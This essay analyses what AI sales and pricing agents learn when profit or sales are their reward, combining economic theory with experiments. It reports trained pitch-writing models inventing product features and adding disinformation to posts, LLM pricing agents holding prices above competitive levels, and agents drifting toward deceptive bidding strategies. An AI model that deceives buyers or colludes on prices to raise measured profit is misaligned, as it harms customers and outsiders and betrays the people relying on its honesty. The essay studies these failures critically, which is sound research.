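# What AI agents learn when profit or sales are the training signal

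## How profit becomes a training signal

Companies increasingly let commercial results shape the behaviour of AI systems. A firm can adjust a model according to the sales it makes, run several versions of a product and keep the one that earns most, or instruct a finished model to make money. The system then tends to do whatever raises measured sales or profit, which may mean matching products to buyers better or making advertisements more misleading.

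El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, built a small version of the first arrangement. They had a language model write two sales pitches from the description of an electronics product listed on Amazon. A second language model played twenty different customers, who each read both pitches and chose one. El and Zou discarded the less popular pitch and trained the first model to make text like the winner more probable. The instructions told the model to stay truthful. Even so, one model, which they had also trained to predict the customers' written thoughts about the pitches, advertised a watch case as made of "soft and flexible silicone material" when the product description did not mention silicone. The customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check the claim.

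The customers' votes were the reward signal, the number that a learning system is adjusted to increase. In effect, the winning pitch scored one and the loser scored zero. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A language model's parameters, billions of numerical weights, determine its policy by setting the probability of each possible next word. After a model has been trained on a very large body of text, fine-tuning changes those weights by training it further on a narrower task.

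Reinforcement learning is the general method of improving a policy through reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the loop: the agent takes an action, the action moves its environment from one state to another, and a reward for the new state comes back. The agent's policy changes a little and the loop starts again. Most algorithms try to increase a weighted sum of rewards over time,

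r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below one, so that later rewards count for less. El and Zou's basic procedure is a blunt relative of this, since it copies winners and ignores the margin. A pitch that wins by eleven votes to nine teaches as much as one that wins by twenty to none.

Meta has used a finer version of this method on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta started with old advertisements that had run in several wordings with the same picture and target audience. Meta used them to train a reward model to predict which of two wordings would draw more clicks. It then used reinforcement learning to train the ad-writing model to produce text with high predicted scores, with penalties for long text and for differing too much from the original model.

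### Three routes from profit to behaviour

A firm trains an agent on profit when it updates the agent's parameters based on the money or sales the agent brings in. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model this way to bargain with several buyers over a range of similar products. The model was rewarded at the end for the surplus it had extracted across all its deals. It got better at steering each buyer to a suitable product, although no part of the reward was specifically for matching buyers with products. Experiments like this give the clearest evidence of what an agent learns from training, because researchers can run the same model on the same tasks before and after training and attribute the difference to the training. However, the buyers are usually simulated, so the agent may learn the quirks of the simulation rather than how to sell to real people.

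Field trials avoid that problem but can make it harder to isolate the effect of training. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent made by his company, on 100 live websites. Javo was trained partly on pairs of replies from real conversations. This training favored replies that came before a stated intent to buy, a booking or a sales lead over replies that came before a stall or an exit. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo raised the rate of purchases and other target actions by 21.6% relative to a general-purpose model in the same interface. But Javo was built on Qwen3-32B and the general-purpose model was GPT-5.2, so the live comparison cannot separate the effect of the sales training from the difference between those two models.

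In selection by sales, a firm or a market keeps the designs that sell and drops the rest, whether or not any single agent learns. The usual tool is the A/B test. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes its use at Microsoft. A firm randomly assigns visitors to the existing version of its website or a changed one, then compares the groups on a criterion chosen beforehand. On its property site, Microsoft tested six designs of a "Find a home" box by average revenue per user, and the winner raised revenue by almost 10%. The designers did not need to know in advance which would win. Only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve.

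An A/B test is strong evidence of what a criterion rewards, because the customers are real and are randomly assigned to the versions they see. But it is no evidence that a system has learned anything, and little evidence of what the designers wanted.

In the third route, someone tells an already trained model to maximise profit, without training it further. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), two copies of GPT-4 with that instruction chose how much to produce in a simulated market. Prices averaged from 110% to over 180% of the competitive price, the level at which neither seller could gain by changing its own decision alone. GPT-4's parameters did not change. A model can adapt during such a session because its prompt contains the results of earlier rounds, but that adaptation is lost when the session ends. The result therefore shows how a model trained for other purposes behaves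 when told to maximise profit, but it cannot show that profit taught the model to behave that way.

Some experiments fall between these categories. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents compete in a bidding arena, revise themselves as they go, and drift towards deceptive strategies. Their revisions carry over from one contest to the next as written instructions, which a firm can read and delete far more easily than it can undo a change in parameters.

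### Selection that nobody intends

The idea that profit can shape behaviour without anyone aiming at it comes from economics. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) responded to the standard assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that under uncertainty each action has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap, so the advice to maximise profit does not determine which action a firm should take. He looked to the market for the explanation instead, where firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended.

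In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be a day later, even though no traveller planned it. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too. Alchian added that firms copy whatever visibly successful firms have in common, often badly, and that some of the bad copies turn out to be improvements.

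In Alchian's account, surviving firms need not be the best possible, because a firm has only to beat its actual rivals and can last a long time through luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs and each pair stops when their scores are level again. After ten years of eight-hour days, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. How common a practice becomes depends on the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. Text generators affect the first probability. In Meta's trial, advertisers who had the click-trained model created 18.5% more variations of their ads than those with the older model, which gave Facebook's delivery system more ads to choose from.

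Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, turned Alchian's extreme case into an experiment. Twenty agents, all running the same Claude model but with different written instructions, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each answer earned 100 units. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and were not told the payment rule. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, errors were free but each token of output (roughly a word fragment) cost one unit. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, because the surviving instructions produced little of the written working that the model needs to get long multiplications right.

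In the comparison group, where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs that rise could be due to chance. Some of the climb to 94% may therefore come from the rewording step. The fall to 10% went in the opposite direction, and selection is its only plausible cause. The fall also supports Alchian's point about relative standing, because the average agent in the second market ended up spending less on output than its ancestors but still lost money, spending 160 units to earn 100.

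Later economists narrowed the argument. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review models in which it fails. A firm that maximises expected profit for its owners pays out any surplus above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The rules that survive longest are therefore different from the rules that earn most on average. Prices also shift as firms grow and shrink, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, used separate data on real firms' quantities and prices and found that technical efficiency and demand have opposing effects on survival. Earlier studies based on revenue had combined these effects, but survival alone doesn't show whether a firm had low costs or high prices.

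The same caution applies to selection among AI agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that a vendor could succeed by offering sellers pricing agents that keep prices high when they interact with each other. Sellers would then choose the agents for their returns, without needing to know where those returns came from.

### What a sale records

A sale records that somebody accepted an offer at a price. If a phone case costs $8 to supply and sells for $20, the reward is $12. We can infer from the purchase that the buyer expected the case to be worth at least $20, but we can infer little else. The reward is the same if the buyer would have paid $60, if the case cracks in a week and the buyer throws it away without seeking a refund, or if the factory polluted a river. A full measure of welfare would count the buyer's gain and the harm to others as well as the profit, but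 the transaction includes neither figure.

Firms can record what happens after a sale. Tannenbaum's trial subtracted refunds and cancellations from revenue until 30 days after the trial closed. This captures regret when customers ask for their money back in time, but misses regret over small purchases or regret that comes after the deadline.

Sales lost later are harder to include in the training signal. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a bug made Bing, Microsoft's search engine, show very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better beside bad results. An automatic rule that kept whichever version earned more per user would have kept the bug. Kohavi and colleagues expected such users to switch to a competitor eventually, and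 they recommended judging experiments mainly by how often people come back.

### Delayed and scattered consequences

Credit assignment means working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later result. Delay makes this hard partly because the discount factor shrinks distant rewards. At γ = 0.99 per day, a dollar lost a year from now counts as about two and a half cents today. Other events also happen in the meantime, so the loss could have many causes.

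*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies this difficulty in a simulated produce wholesaler that a model runs for 90 days. Restaurants that receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce a customer's volume by two thirds. The model can prevent this by buying emergency stock at about two and a half times the wholesale price. In the 323 runs where customers reacted this way, models connected the falling orders with their own short deliveries 21.4% of the time. In 3.7% of the runs, they both made the connection and protected every customer within three mornings. These were general-purpose models that had not been trained on the task, so the figures measure how well a model reasons about delay when it is assigned to make a profit.

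When the researchers optimised a daily score for restocking single items, the score rose but the 90-day profit fell, because delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash make one day's decisions affect later days. They eventually went back to a recorded morning late in the quarter and ran four continuations from it, with identical chance events. Each continuation earned a reward of one if it finished with more profit than the original run and zero otherwise. All four shared the same past, so any difference in their final profit came from decisions made after that morning. The reward can therefore be attributed to a stretch of 5 to 30 mornings, but not to a single order. On a business the model had not seen, the trained version withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained version. The gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard error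 of $1,133, which is compatible with no gain.

Commercial developers often do the opposite and reward something that happens sooner. Jiang and colleagues write that purchases were the true goal of the Facebook model, but so few viewings led to a purchase that the data were noisy, so they used clicks instead. *RELATE* (2026) describes a system that writes advertisements and is rewarded partly for the rate of completed purchases or similar actions. It reports the same problem of sparse and delayed feedback and adds a credit-assignment method to handle it. An early signal is easier to learn from, but it doesn't measure what happens afterward.

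In another approach, described in *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for the right to act, and payments between them carry credit back to those whose earlier work made a later success possible. Agents that bid more than their contribution is worth go bankrupt. However, the payments reach only participants in the auction, and anyone outside it who is harmed by the agents' actions cannot bid.

Bansal and colleagues dealt with one such gap by deducting from profit an estimate of the orders lost in the 28 days after the quarter ends. Without this deduction, a model could have neglected its customers in the last weeks of the quarter and let the losses fall after the final day. They could include the loss because they knew it existed and roughly what it would cost the wholesaler. Pollution from the delivery trucks never costs the wholesaler anything, so a longer horizon or better credit assignment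 would not bring it into the reward. The formula would need a different kind of entry for it.

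## Where profit and welfare part

Economists call pollution from a delivery truck an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. Consumer surplus is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price paid. Together with profit, these give a simple measure of welfare:

welfare = profit + consumer surplus − external harm.

An agent trained on profit gets feedback only on the profit part of welfare. Training reinforces a change in behaviour that adds a dollar of profit, whether buyers gain five dollars from it or lose five. Measuring welfare in dollars is crude, since it counts a dollar the same whoever receives it and requires putting a money value on harms such as illness. But it is enough to work out when profit is a good guide to welfare.

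In a single sale, the product costs the seller c, the price is p, the buyer gets something worth v, and outsiders suffer harm h. Profit is p − c and consumer surplus is v − p. Welfare is their sum minus the harm, or v − c − h. The price cancels out because it only moves money from buyer to seller. The seller wants the sale if p is above c, and the buyer agrees if the product seems worth at least p. If the buyer judges correctly and nobody else is harmed, v is at least p and p is above c, so the sale adds to welfare.

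When buyers are informed and sales have no externalities, harmful sales don't happen. Competition enables beneficial sales that might otherwise not happen, because when rivals push the price close to cost, almost everyone who values the product above its cost can buy it. A seller facing this competition can't earn more by raising the price, so it has to cut costs or offer something buyers value more. Under these conditions, an agent that learns to raise profit will generally raise welfare too.

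### An honest pitch and an exaggerated one

Suppose an agent writes the sales pitch for a product that costs $6 to supply and sells for $10, and 100 people visit the page. After an honest pitch, 30 of them buy, and the product is worth $12 to each. Profit is 30 × $4 = $120, consumer surplus is 30 × $2 = $60, and welfare is $180.

An exaggerated pitch persuades ten more people to buy, who find the product is worth only $4 to them. Profit rises to 40 × $4 = $160. Each of the ten is $6 worse off, which cancels the $60 surplus of the other 30 buyers, and welfare falls to $160. The reward per visitor is $1.20 for the honest pitch and $1.60 for the exaggerated one, so training on profit pushes the agent toward exaggeration. The misled buyers lose $60, of which $40 goes to the seller. The other $20 is wasted because the seller spent $60 supplying products worth only $40 to those buyers.

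If misled buyers can return the product for their $10 and the seller has to write off the returned goods, each refund turns a $4 profit into a $6 loss. With four refunds, the seller earns $120 by exaggerating, the same as by being honest. With five, the seller earns $110, so exaggerating is less profitable than honesty once more than four of the ten misled buyers get their money back.

The threshold of four in ten is the seller's margin as a share of the price, (p − c)/p. For a download that costs ten cents to supply and sells for $10, the threshold is 99%. Refunds are therefore a weak deterrent for software and other goods that cost almost nothing to copy.

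| Pitch | Profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare | Welfare if each sale also does $1 of outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $120 | $60 | $180 | $150 |
| Exaggerated, no refunds | $160 | $0 | $160 | $120 |
| Exaggerated, five refunds | $110 | $30 | $140 | $100 |

Refunds help the buyers who claim them, but welfare is lower with five refunds than with none, because five products that were worth $4 each to somebody are thrown away. Refunds raise welfare only if the prospect of them brings the seller back to the honest pitch. A trained agent will go back to it only if the firm subtracts refunds from the reward. If the firm calculates the reward at the checkout, the agent will keep learning to exaggerate while the firm loses money.

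### Harm to people outside the sale

Exaggeration lowers welfare by $20 without the outside harm in the table's last column and by $30 with it. Profit is the same in both cases, so the agent receives the same rewards and learns the same behaviour.

Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* is the classic account of this gap. It distinguishes the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which includes the effects on everyone. Investors seeking their own gain move resources to wherever the private return is highest, which maximizes national output only if private and social returns are equal. The returns differ when someone serving a paying customer also helps others who cannot be charged for the benefit, or harms others who cannot be compensated. One of Pigou's examples was factory smoke. He cited a 1918 comparison of household washing in smoky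 Manchester and clean Harrogate, which put the extra cost of fuel and washing materials in Manchester at more than £290,000 a year.

Some externalities benefit outsiders. A lamp at the door of a private house also lights the street, and inventors often lose most of the reward for an improvement once others copy it. Profit gives an agent too little reason to produce such benefits. Pigou proposed taxes on activities that harm outsiders and subsidies, which he called bounties, for activities that help them.

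He also warned against counting every outsider's loss as external harm. When a better machine lowers the price of a product, owners of old machines lose income, but buyers gain at least as much. The loss to a rival whose customers move to a cheaper seller therefore does not belong in the external harm term.

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that Pigou's approach obscures the choice to be made. Protecting a factory's neighbours harms the factory, so the question is which harm to allow. Coase imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land, where a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that payment by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps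 the same number of cattle under both rules, and the law affects only who pays whom.

This holds when bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When smoke drifts over a whole town, those costs can easily exceed the gain from an agreement. In the worked example, the total harm is $30 or $40. If thousands of people share it, none of them will spend an afternoon negotiating over it. According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists took most interest in Coase's first four sections, which fill only seven and a half of his 44 pages.

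Coase thought governments should sometimes leave a harm alone, because regulation has its own costs, officials make mistakes and face political pressure, and fixing the harm can cost more than tolerating it. His argument changes how to choose a remedy, but a seller's profit still leaves out the harm when no bargain takes place.

### Quality that buyers cannot check

The exaggerated pitch works because visitors cannot tell beforehand what the product will be worth to them. El and Zou's simulated customers were in the same position when they read that a watch case was silicone. Pigou had already noted that sellers had little reason to deceive railway companies, which had testing departments, and more reason to deceive the poor and ignorant buyers of patent medicines. He thought deception usually had a negative social product because it draws resources into making things people would not otherwise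 have bought.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that the damage can go well beyond the people who are cheated. In his model, used cars vary in quality evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a potential buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't see a car's quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality up to 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars then withdraw them. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth only 0.75p to buyers, so no trade takes place.

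The worked example is close to a collapse of this kind. The 40 people who buy after the exaggerated pitch value the product at $10 on average, exactly its price. If the pitch misled an eleventh person into buying, the average would fall to about $9.85. Visitors who knew these odds, but not which group they belonged to, would then do better to buy nothing. Even an honest seller would lose these customers if they couldn't tell its pitch from an exaggerated one, and the $180 of welfare from the honest trade would disappear.

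Akerlof emphasised this loss of legitimate business as a cost of dishonesty. A dishonest seller also imposes an externality on honest ones, since each exaggeration makes buyers more suspicious of every seller. Akerlof listed guarantees, professional licences, chains and brand names among the institutions that counteract the problem. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate, because they know whose products to avoid.

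### When reputation keeps sellers honest

The prospect of retaliation by buyers is the market's best defence against exaggerated sales claims. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether it could work without courts. They assumed that buyers share information freely, so a seller who cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. Even then, a seller will cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good quality, because it has no future profit to lose. To prevent cheating, buyers have to pay enough above cost that the seller's future profit is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

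Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated the extra payment. Let c be the cost of the good version, c₀ the cost of the worst version a seller could pass off as good, and r the interest rate over the time between purchases. A cheat earns p − c₀ once and leaves the market. An honest seller earns p − c now and in every later period, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. Honesty pays at least as well when

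p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

If the good version costs $6 to make and the shoddy one costs $2, cheating saves the seller $4. With yearly purchases and 5% interest, a premium of 20 cents is enough to keep the seller honest. If people buy the product once in ten years, interest between purchases comes to 63% and the premium has to be about $2.52. The premium also has to be larger when defects are hard to notice, as with many safety features. If buyers find out the true quality only one time in ten, the premium needed for yearly purchases rises from 20 cents to $2.

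The defence is therefore strong for groceries and weak for mattresses. It can work even when customers remain unsure about a product's quality after using it. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) found that firms with better products still have more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

In the worked example, a bad reputation hurts the seller only if the ten misled buyers warn others. They would not have bought after an honest pitch, so the seller loses nothing when they stay away. Suppose the 30 satisfied customers would come back every year, and interest is 5%. The future profit from each of them is then worth $4/0.05 = $80 today, so losing even one to a warning would outweigh the $40 gained by exaggerating once. If they came back only every ten years, each would be worth about $6.36, and the seller would have to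 lose seven to outweigh the gain. On a website where the seller can change its name and start again, warnings may cost it nothing.

This is in tension with the case for competition. Competition that pushes prices down to cost helps buyers when they can see what they are getting, but it removes the premium that makes a reputation worth protecting. Klein and Leffler answered that firms compete away the premium by spending money they cannot recover if they fail, for example on advertising a brand. The brand acts as a kind of deposit because it would lose its value if the firm cheated.

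When an agent exaggerates, the damage to the firm's reputation reduces its later sales, often in unrelated conversations. If the agent's reward covers only the current conversation, a firm with every reason to be honest can still train it to cheat customers. Bansal and colleagues' deduction for lost future orders is one way to include some of that loss in the reward. Reputation protects much less against externalities, because a satisfied customer may never hear about the harm and loses nothing from it.

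### Charges that buyers overlook

Competition can fail to eliminate hidden charges, even when advertising is free and an honest rival could expose them to win customers. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why. In its hypothetical example, a room costs the Hilton hotel chain $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it for $80 and recovers the other $20 from guests who don't think about parking and telephone charges when they book. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with no extras and warns everybody about Hilton's charges.

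A guest who understands the warning can stay at Hilton, bring a mobile phone and take a taxi. If the guest values the inconvenience at $10, the stay is equivalent to paying $90, which is still better than $100 at Transparent. The warning makes the guest less profitable for Hilton but brings Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

In the full model, some guests know about the charges from the start. With these figures, competing hotels can keep the charges hidden if more than half of the guests overlook them. If 60% do, the advertised price settles at $88. Guests who overlook the extras pay $108 in total and subsidise the informed guests, whose total is $98, made up of the $88 price and $10 of inconvenience from avoiding the extras. That effort is wasted because the extras cost nothing to provide, and the waste averages $4 across all guests.

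The hotels make no profit overall, so their accounts would give no sign of exploitation. But a pricing agent trained on profit in this market would lose both kinds of guest whenever it tried a single honest price, and would learn to go back to hidden charges. Gabaix and Laibson cite surveys suggesting that customers often overlook charges. Only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer, and half the respondents to a UK Treasury survey had no information about their own bank's fees for common services.

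Customers learn to avoid charges, and they pay less in bank fees the longer they stay with a bank. But Gabaix and Laibson expect firms to respond with new kinds of charges, and new customers haven't yet learned about the old ones. An agent that can easily try many variations could find new charges faster than customers learn to avoid them, though the 2006 model doesn't cover that case.

Self-control problems can produce the same pattern even when buyers can see all the charges. Someone buys a year's gym membership expecting to go twice a week, and goes twice a month. They knew the price and the facilities, and misjudged only how often they would go. Gabaix and Laibson refer to work by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, in which people who do not recognise their self-control problems subsidise those who do. Self-control problems also make consumer surplus harder to define.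 A person may want a late-night purchase at the time and regret it the next morning. The sale records only the valuation at the time of purchase, and the welfare formula doesn't determine whether to use that one or the later one.

### Power over prices

The worked example held the price at $10, as competition might. A seller with no close rivals could charge the 30 honest buyers $12 each. Profit would rise from $120 to $180 and consumer surplus would fall to zero. Welfare would stay at $180, because the higher price only moves money from buyers to the seller.

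A high price reduces welfare when it turns buyers away. Suppose a product costs $6 to supply, 30 visitors value it at $12, and another 20 value it at $8. At a price of $8, all 50 would buy, and welfare would be 30 × $6 + 20 × $2 = $220, but profit would be 50 × $2 = $100. At $12, only the first 30 would buy, and profit and welfare would both be 30 × $6 = $180. An agent trained on profit would therefore settle on $12 and leave $40 of possible welfare unrealised. No one has deceived anybody, and better information for buyers would not change the result.

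Pigou pointed out a different cost of imperfect competition. When a few large sellers share a market, each can profit from advertising that only takes customers from the others. If the seller in the example won ten buyers from a rival with an identical product, price and cost, it would gain $40 and the rival would lose $40. Society would be poorer by the cost of the advertising. Pigou accepted that other advertising is useful because it tells people about things they need and would not otherwise have heard of. A reward based on clicks or sales, like the one Meta used for its ad-writing model, does not distinguish this useful advertising from advertising that only moves customers between sellers.

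He argued similarly that skill at getting a better price benefits the person who has it but adds nothing to total output. The bargaining agent trained by Liu and colleagues could add to welfare by steering buyers to products that suited them, but any gain from holding out for a higher price on the same product was a transfer from buyer to seller.

### Work that the reward does not measure

The gaps described so far are between a firm and other people. There can also be a gap inside the firm, between what the owners want and what they can reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. They used the example of a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill what was in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written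 expression. Some may even cheat. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her pupils answers to the state's tests to improve her own performance rating.

In the model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and the strain on the worker depends on the total. A higher reward for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. This helped explain why firms use bonuses much less than earlier theories predicted. Those theories treated work as a single task, where a stronger incentive produces more effort.

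The argument applies even though software does not get tired, because it requires only that doing more of the rewarded thing means doing less of something else. A sales agent has limited space in each reply, so a sentence about the product's faults takes the place of one that might close the sale. Holmstrom and Milgrom also noted that their analysis does not depend on the worker disliking risk, which would be a poor assumption for software. A fixed wage has no exact equivalent in training, though, because an agent learns nothing from a constant reward. The closest equivalent is to leave sales out of the reward.

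Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed two further remedies. An employer can put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones into separate jobs, and give strong incentives only for the easily measured work. A firm could likewise have one agent sell and another, not rewarded for sales, answer customers' questions. They also suggested restricting what a worker is allowed to do, which is most useful where performance is hard to measure.

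In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". His example was the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. The bank had rewarded account sales because it expected them to bring in business, but phony accounts counted toward the bonus without bringing in any.

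## What language models learn from simulated sales and bargaining

Like Wells Fargo's bonuses, the simulated customers' votes in El and Zou's experiment could reward fabrication. El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each with about eight billion parameters. They used 1,024 electronics products for training and another 1,024 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all twenty customers from short character biographies, such as one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and loves her dog. El and Zou also ran the experiment with campaign statements for election candidates and with social media posts about news articles.

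Their simpler method, which copies the winning pitches, is called rejection fine-tuning. If m* is the winning pitch for a product a, training minimises the loss

L₁ = −E[log π(m* | a)],

where π(m* | a) is the probability that the model assigns to the winning pitch and E is the average over products. The loss falls as the winners become more probable. Each training example includes the private reasoning that the model wrote before the pitch, so training reinforces that too.

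The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the customers' written thoughts t₁ to t₂₀ about the two pitches m₁ and m₂:

L₂ = L₁ − E[log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)].

The model can learn more from a comment that a pitch was vague about materials than from a lost vote. Truthfulness appears only as an instruction in the prompt, and neither training loss includes a term for it.

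Choosing the better of two pitches has a limited effect on rare behaviour. Suppose a small share q of pitches contain a false claim, and such a pitch beats an honest one with probability w. The share of winners with a false claim is then about 2qw. This share stays at q if false claims make no difference to customers (w = ½) and doubles if pitches with false claims always beat honest ones (w = 1). A model that copied its winners in exact proportion could therefore at most double its rate of false claims in one round of training.

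### How much the false claims sold

El and Zou gave GPT-4o each pitch with its product description and asked whether the pitch misrepresented the product. They measured sales by having customers choose between a pitch from the trained model and one from the same model before training.

| Model | Win rate against untrained version | Pitches that misrepresent the product | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
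| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% | – |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% | – |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% | +14.0% |

The paper's headline result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the 6.3% comes from rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning sold slightly more than text feedback but raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 6.3% is also the amount by which the win rate exceeded 50%, not an increase in sales, because every customer had to choose one of two pitches for the same product and could not decline to buy.

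The headline result for elections pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric. Qwen's own gain in vote share with that training method was 2.4 points.

El and Zou kept the same headline figures in the abstract for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2026. After the first version of October 2025, they changed the mean rise in misrepresentation across the four trained models from 19.4% to 29.1%, although the figures for each model stayed the same. The change looks like a correction, because averaging over six models and counting the two untrained ones as zeros gives 19.4%.

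The relative changes are large partly because the starting rates are tiny. Qwen's 57% rise is an increase from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen, which could easily be due to chance. Llama's 14.0% rise is even less reliable, because it comes entirely from one of the three times El and Zou ran GPT-4o over the pitches. GPT-4o flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of those written after text feedback.

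The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by demographic details, such as age and income, instead of biographies. Misrepresentation again rose for both models under both training methods, but the increases were not proportional to the sales gains. Qwen made its largest sales gain with these customers, winning 57.7% of comparisons after text feedback, while its misrepresentation rate rose only from 1.17% to 1.23%.

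False claims cannot explain most of Llama's success either. After text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches. Even if all of those pitches won and honest versions would have won half the time, they would add only 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. The rest must come from better writing or from vague praise that GPT-4o might not flag. In one pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made from "high-quality materials", which the product description neither supported nor contradicted.

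People also preferred the trained model's pitches. In 925 comparisons, participants chose the description by Llama trained with text feedback 520 times, or 56.2%. This was close to its win rate with simulated customers, so the simulation was a fair guide to which pitches people like. But participants only chose between descriptions, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed a false claim after buying. El and Zou point out that simulated customers may become more realistic if people delegate their shopping to AI agents. However, a shopping agent could look up the product's specifications, which the simulated customers could not do.

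Social media produced the clearest increase in falsehood. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to 3.97% after rejection fine-tuning and to 4.79% after text feedback. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both methods more than doubled the disinformation rate, so Qwen did more than reproduce disinformation at the rate found in the winning posts. It may have learned a general habit, such as adding vivid details, that produced new errors. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after text feedback, while Llama's win rate rose by 2.4 points, so training a model to win over an audience that cannot check facts does not always increase falsehood.

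### Bargaining for a share of the gain

Votes for a pitch only roughly measure profit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained models on the money they made from simulated bargaining. A buyer and a seller haggle over an everyday item, such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer will pay at most v_B, and the seller will accept no less than v_S. In each round, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If the rounds run out without a deal, both earn nothing.

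For a deal at price p, the rewards are

buyer: (v_B − p)/(v_B − v_S)
seller: (p − v_S)/(v_B − v_S).

These are the two sides' shares of the surplus, the total gain from trading, and they add up to one. If the buyer's limit is $2.50 and the seller's is $1.50, the surplus is $1, and a price of $2.00 gives each side half. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so every deal produces a surplus. The agents can raise the total surplus across deals only by closing more of them, because the price they agree on only determines how each surplus is split.

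Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer against an untrained copy of itself, and also as a seller against an untrained buyer. The untrained side did not know the trained side's limit, only the range in which it lay. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. In both, the model tries the same scenario 16 times, and training makes the more profitable attempts more probable. The algorithms differ in how they restrain large changes to the model.

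With either algorithm, training a buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, or 45 cents in the rice example. Training a seller raised it by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The CISPO-trained seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer's average result from a deal fell from a gain of 63% of the surplus to a loss of 3%.

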